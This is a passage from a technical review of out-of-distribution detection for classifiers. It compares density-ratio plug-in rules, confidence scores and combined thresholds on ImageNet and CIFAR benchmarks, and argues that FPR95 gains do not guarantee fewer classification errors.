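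With ImageNet as the training set and no outlier data, whether the combination helped depended on the density estimate. The plug-in with the residual score beat softmax confidence on five of eight outlier sets, while the version with summed feature values did worse than confidence on all eight. On celebrity faces, the figures were 0.145 with the residual score, 0.337 with summed feature values and 0.241 for confidence alone. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that with poor ratio estimates their rule often does worse than SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies a function of confidence by a function of the outlier score.

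They also varied the share of outliers in the CIFAR-100 test. When only 1% of inputs were outliers, softmax confidence and all the plug-in estimators scored between 0.062 and 0.065. Outlier Exposure, which was trained on the mixture of web images, scored between 0.082 and 0.085. With so few outliers, most accepted errors are wrong labels, which the density ratio can do little to reduce.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive a similar rule for a system that must accept at least a share t of in-distribution inputs. It should flag inputs with a high value of

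(1 − m) + w · p_out/p_in, with w = α·t/(1 − α)

Here α is the weight given to accepted outliers relative to wrong labels. With equal weights and t = 0.95, w is 0.95. The weight on the density term follows from the user's priorities and needs no tuning if both estimates are accurate.

Their experiments come closest to testing the ratio itself. They trained a discriminator on features from an ImageNet classifier, using clean samples of the same outliers that appeared in the test. An engineer would rarely have such samples. The table averages two rates over all acceptance rates: the error rate on accepted in-distribution images and the share of outliers accepted.

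| Outliers | Confidence alone | Ratio alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.5% | 14.1% | 6.1% |
| NINCO | 13.6% | 14.0% | 8.1% |
| iNaturalist | 9.4% | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| Textures | 12.2% | 11.8% | 4.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 11.1% | 14.0% | 7.4% |

The ratio alone did worse than softmax confidence on three of the five sets, even though it was trained on the right outliers. The combination roughly halved the error in most cases. Franc and colleagues also prove that this combined task, like detection itself, cannot be solved reliably from in-distribution data alone without assumptions about the distributions.

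Without outlier data, the gains may be small. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) retested the plug-in estimator with different networks. They measured the share of mistakes among accepted inputs, counting both wrong labels and outliers, and averaged it over acceptance rates. On CIFAR-100, the plug-in with the residual score lowered this average from 20.3% to 19.9% with near outliers and from 36.8% to 35.7% with far ones. On ImageNet, it was slightly worse than confidence alone with both kinds of outliers.

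Using an OOD score alone could worsen results much more. On ImageNet, the energy score raised the average from 24.1% to 35.6% with near outliers and from 9.8% to 21.4% with far ones. Li, Sha and colleagues had more success with two separate thresholds, accepting an input only if both its confidence and its OOD score were high enough. Adding the Mahalanobis score in this way lowered the ImageNet averages to 22.6% and 7.7%. These last two figures are optimistic because the metric is computed with the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so adding a second score can never make the result worse.

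### Do detectors measure the right quantity?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on classifiers measure whether an input's features are unusual or its label is uncertain, rather than whether the input came from another distribution.

In one demonstration of the problem with features, a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped, and no score computed from those features could fully separate them.

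The test of label uncertainty used ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. These images are in-distribution, but the classifier's prediction is uncertain because more than one label fits. Scores based on logits separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across fourteen networks and three outlier sets, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

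Some of this evidence looks less damaging if the aim is to avoid errors. Flagging a photograph because the classifier scores two objects about equally is a false alarm in OOD detection, but it may prevent a wrong label. Li, Lu and colleagues also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Logit-based scores accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have labeled many of those examples correctly, but FPR95 counts every accepted example as a mistake.

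They recognise this tension and advise researchers to decide whether a model should handle shifted inputs or detect them. In their experiment with CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure improved the detection of most kinds of new image but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of the same ten classes. Narasimhan and colleagues prioritised detection in their test with artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 images, using a measure that penalises accepting a corrupted image even if the classifier labels it correctly. On this measure, their mixture-trained estimator scored 0.185, compared with 0.359 for softmax confidence.

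Li, Lu and colleagues object to scores that fail to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, not to separation as an aim. They call for methods that estimate this probability, which ranks inputs in the same order as the density ratio. The work on costs raises a separate objection, that even a perfect estimate may not be enough to prevent errors.

Paplhám and colleagues tested whether methods that are good at OOD detection are also good at identifying regret, the part of a model's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. They ranked fourteen methods on both tasks. Measuring regret requires knowing how ambiguous each image is, so they used datasets with labels from many people, including about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image.

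On those images, the rankings by regret and by OOD detection had a correlation of just 0.18 for near outliers and 0.04 for far ones. Random variation in training probably doesn't explain this, because two runs of the regret ranking had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation between regret and OOD detection was higher with other loss functions on CIFAR-10 (0.22 to 0.53) and on the dataset of faces (0.64 for near outliers and 0.47 for far ones). On CIFAR-10, ranking methods by how well they avoid total loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by regret, with a correlation of 0.96.

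A one-dimensional example in the same paper shows why the tasks can need different scores even when everything is known exactly. The best score for avoiding total loss flags a region where the data are noisy, the best for avoiding regret flags a region where the true function changes too quickly for the model to follow, and the best for OOD detection flags a region with few training examples. The experiments measured regret only on in-distribution images, so they don't show how well an OOD detector would catch errors on shifted images.

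### When separation is the right aim

Separating distributions is the right aim when any unfamiliar input must go to a person. If a disease is absent from a diagnosis system's training data, every label the system can give it is wrong, and a wrong label may do far more harm than an unnecessary referral. The combined rule represents this with a high c_out, which makes the decision depend mainly on the ratio.

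A classifier's confidence cannot replace the density ratio here. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that a classifier's probabilities describe only how likely the known classes are relative to each other. Suppose a scan has a 90% chance of showing a new disease, and chances of 6% and 4% of showing two known diseases. An ideal classifier gives the known diseases probabilities of 60% and 40%. It gives the same output for a scan with only a 10% chance of showing a new disease, if the chances of the known diseases are 54% and 36%.

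Separation also matters when the two kinds of failure need different responses. If a request to a bank's assistant could be either of two known kinds, the assistant can ask the customer to clarify. A request of an unknown kind should go to a member of staff, and the bank may want to collect such requests to train a new class. A single score for "likely to be wrong" wouldn't distinguish these cases. The assistant still needs a confidence check alongside the outlier detector to catch errors on familiar requests.

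### What an added density term can change

FPR95 is not very informative about wrong labels because its threshold lets the detector flag only 5% of in-distribution inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier labelled 77.3% of test images correctly. With any detection score, the error rate among in-distribution images accepted at this threshold is between 18.6%, if every flagged image had a wrong label, and 23.9%, if none did.

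Adding a density estimate can lower FPR95 without preventing any wrong labels on in-distribution inputs. This happens if the new term lowers the scores of outliers but leaves the order of in-distribution inputs unchanged. The system can also make one fewer error while FPR95 stays the same, if the term moves a wrongly labelled in-distribution input below the threshold and a correctly labelled one above it.

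A detector can improve on FPR95 while catching fewer of the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 in-distribution inputs, and a confidence-based detector flags 50 of the 1,000, including 35 that were mislabeled. Adding a density term lowers FPR95 from 30% to 20%. The detector still flags 50 of the in-distribution inputs, but only 10 of them were mislabeled.

| Accepted mistakes | Original score | With density term |
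|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, from 1,000 in-distribution inputs | 165 | 190 |
| Total if 1,000 outliers also arrive | 465 | 390 |
| Total if 10 outliers also arrive | 168 | 192 |

The same change prevents 75 mistakes when outliers are as common as ordinary inputs, but adds 24 when outliers are rare. The FPR95 improvements from FLatS and NegLabel therefore don't establish that a system using them would make fewer mistakes.
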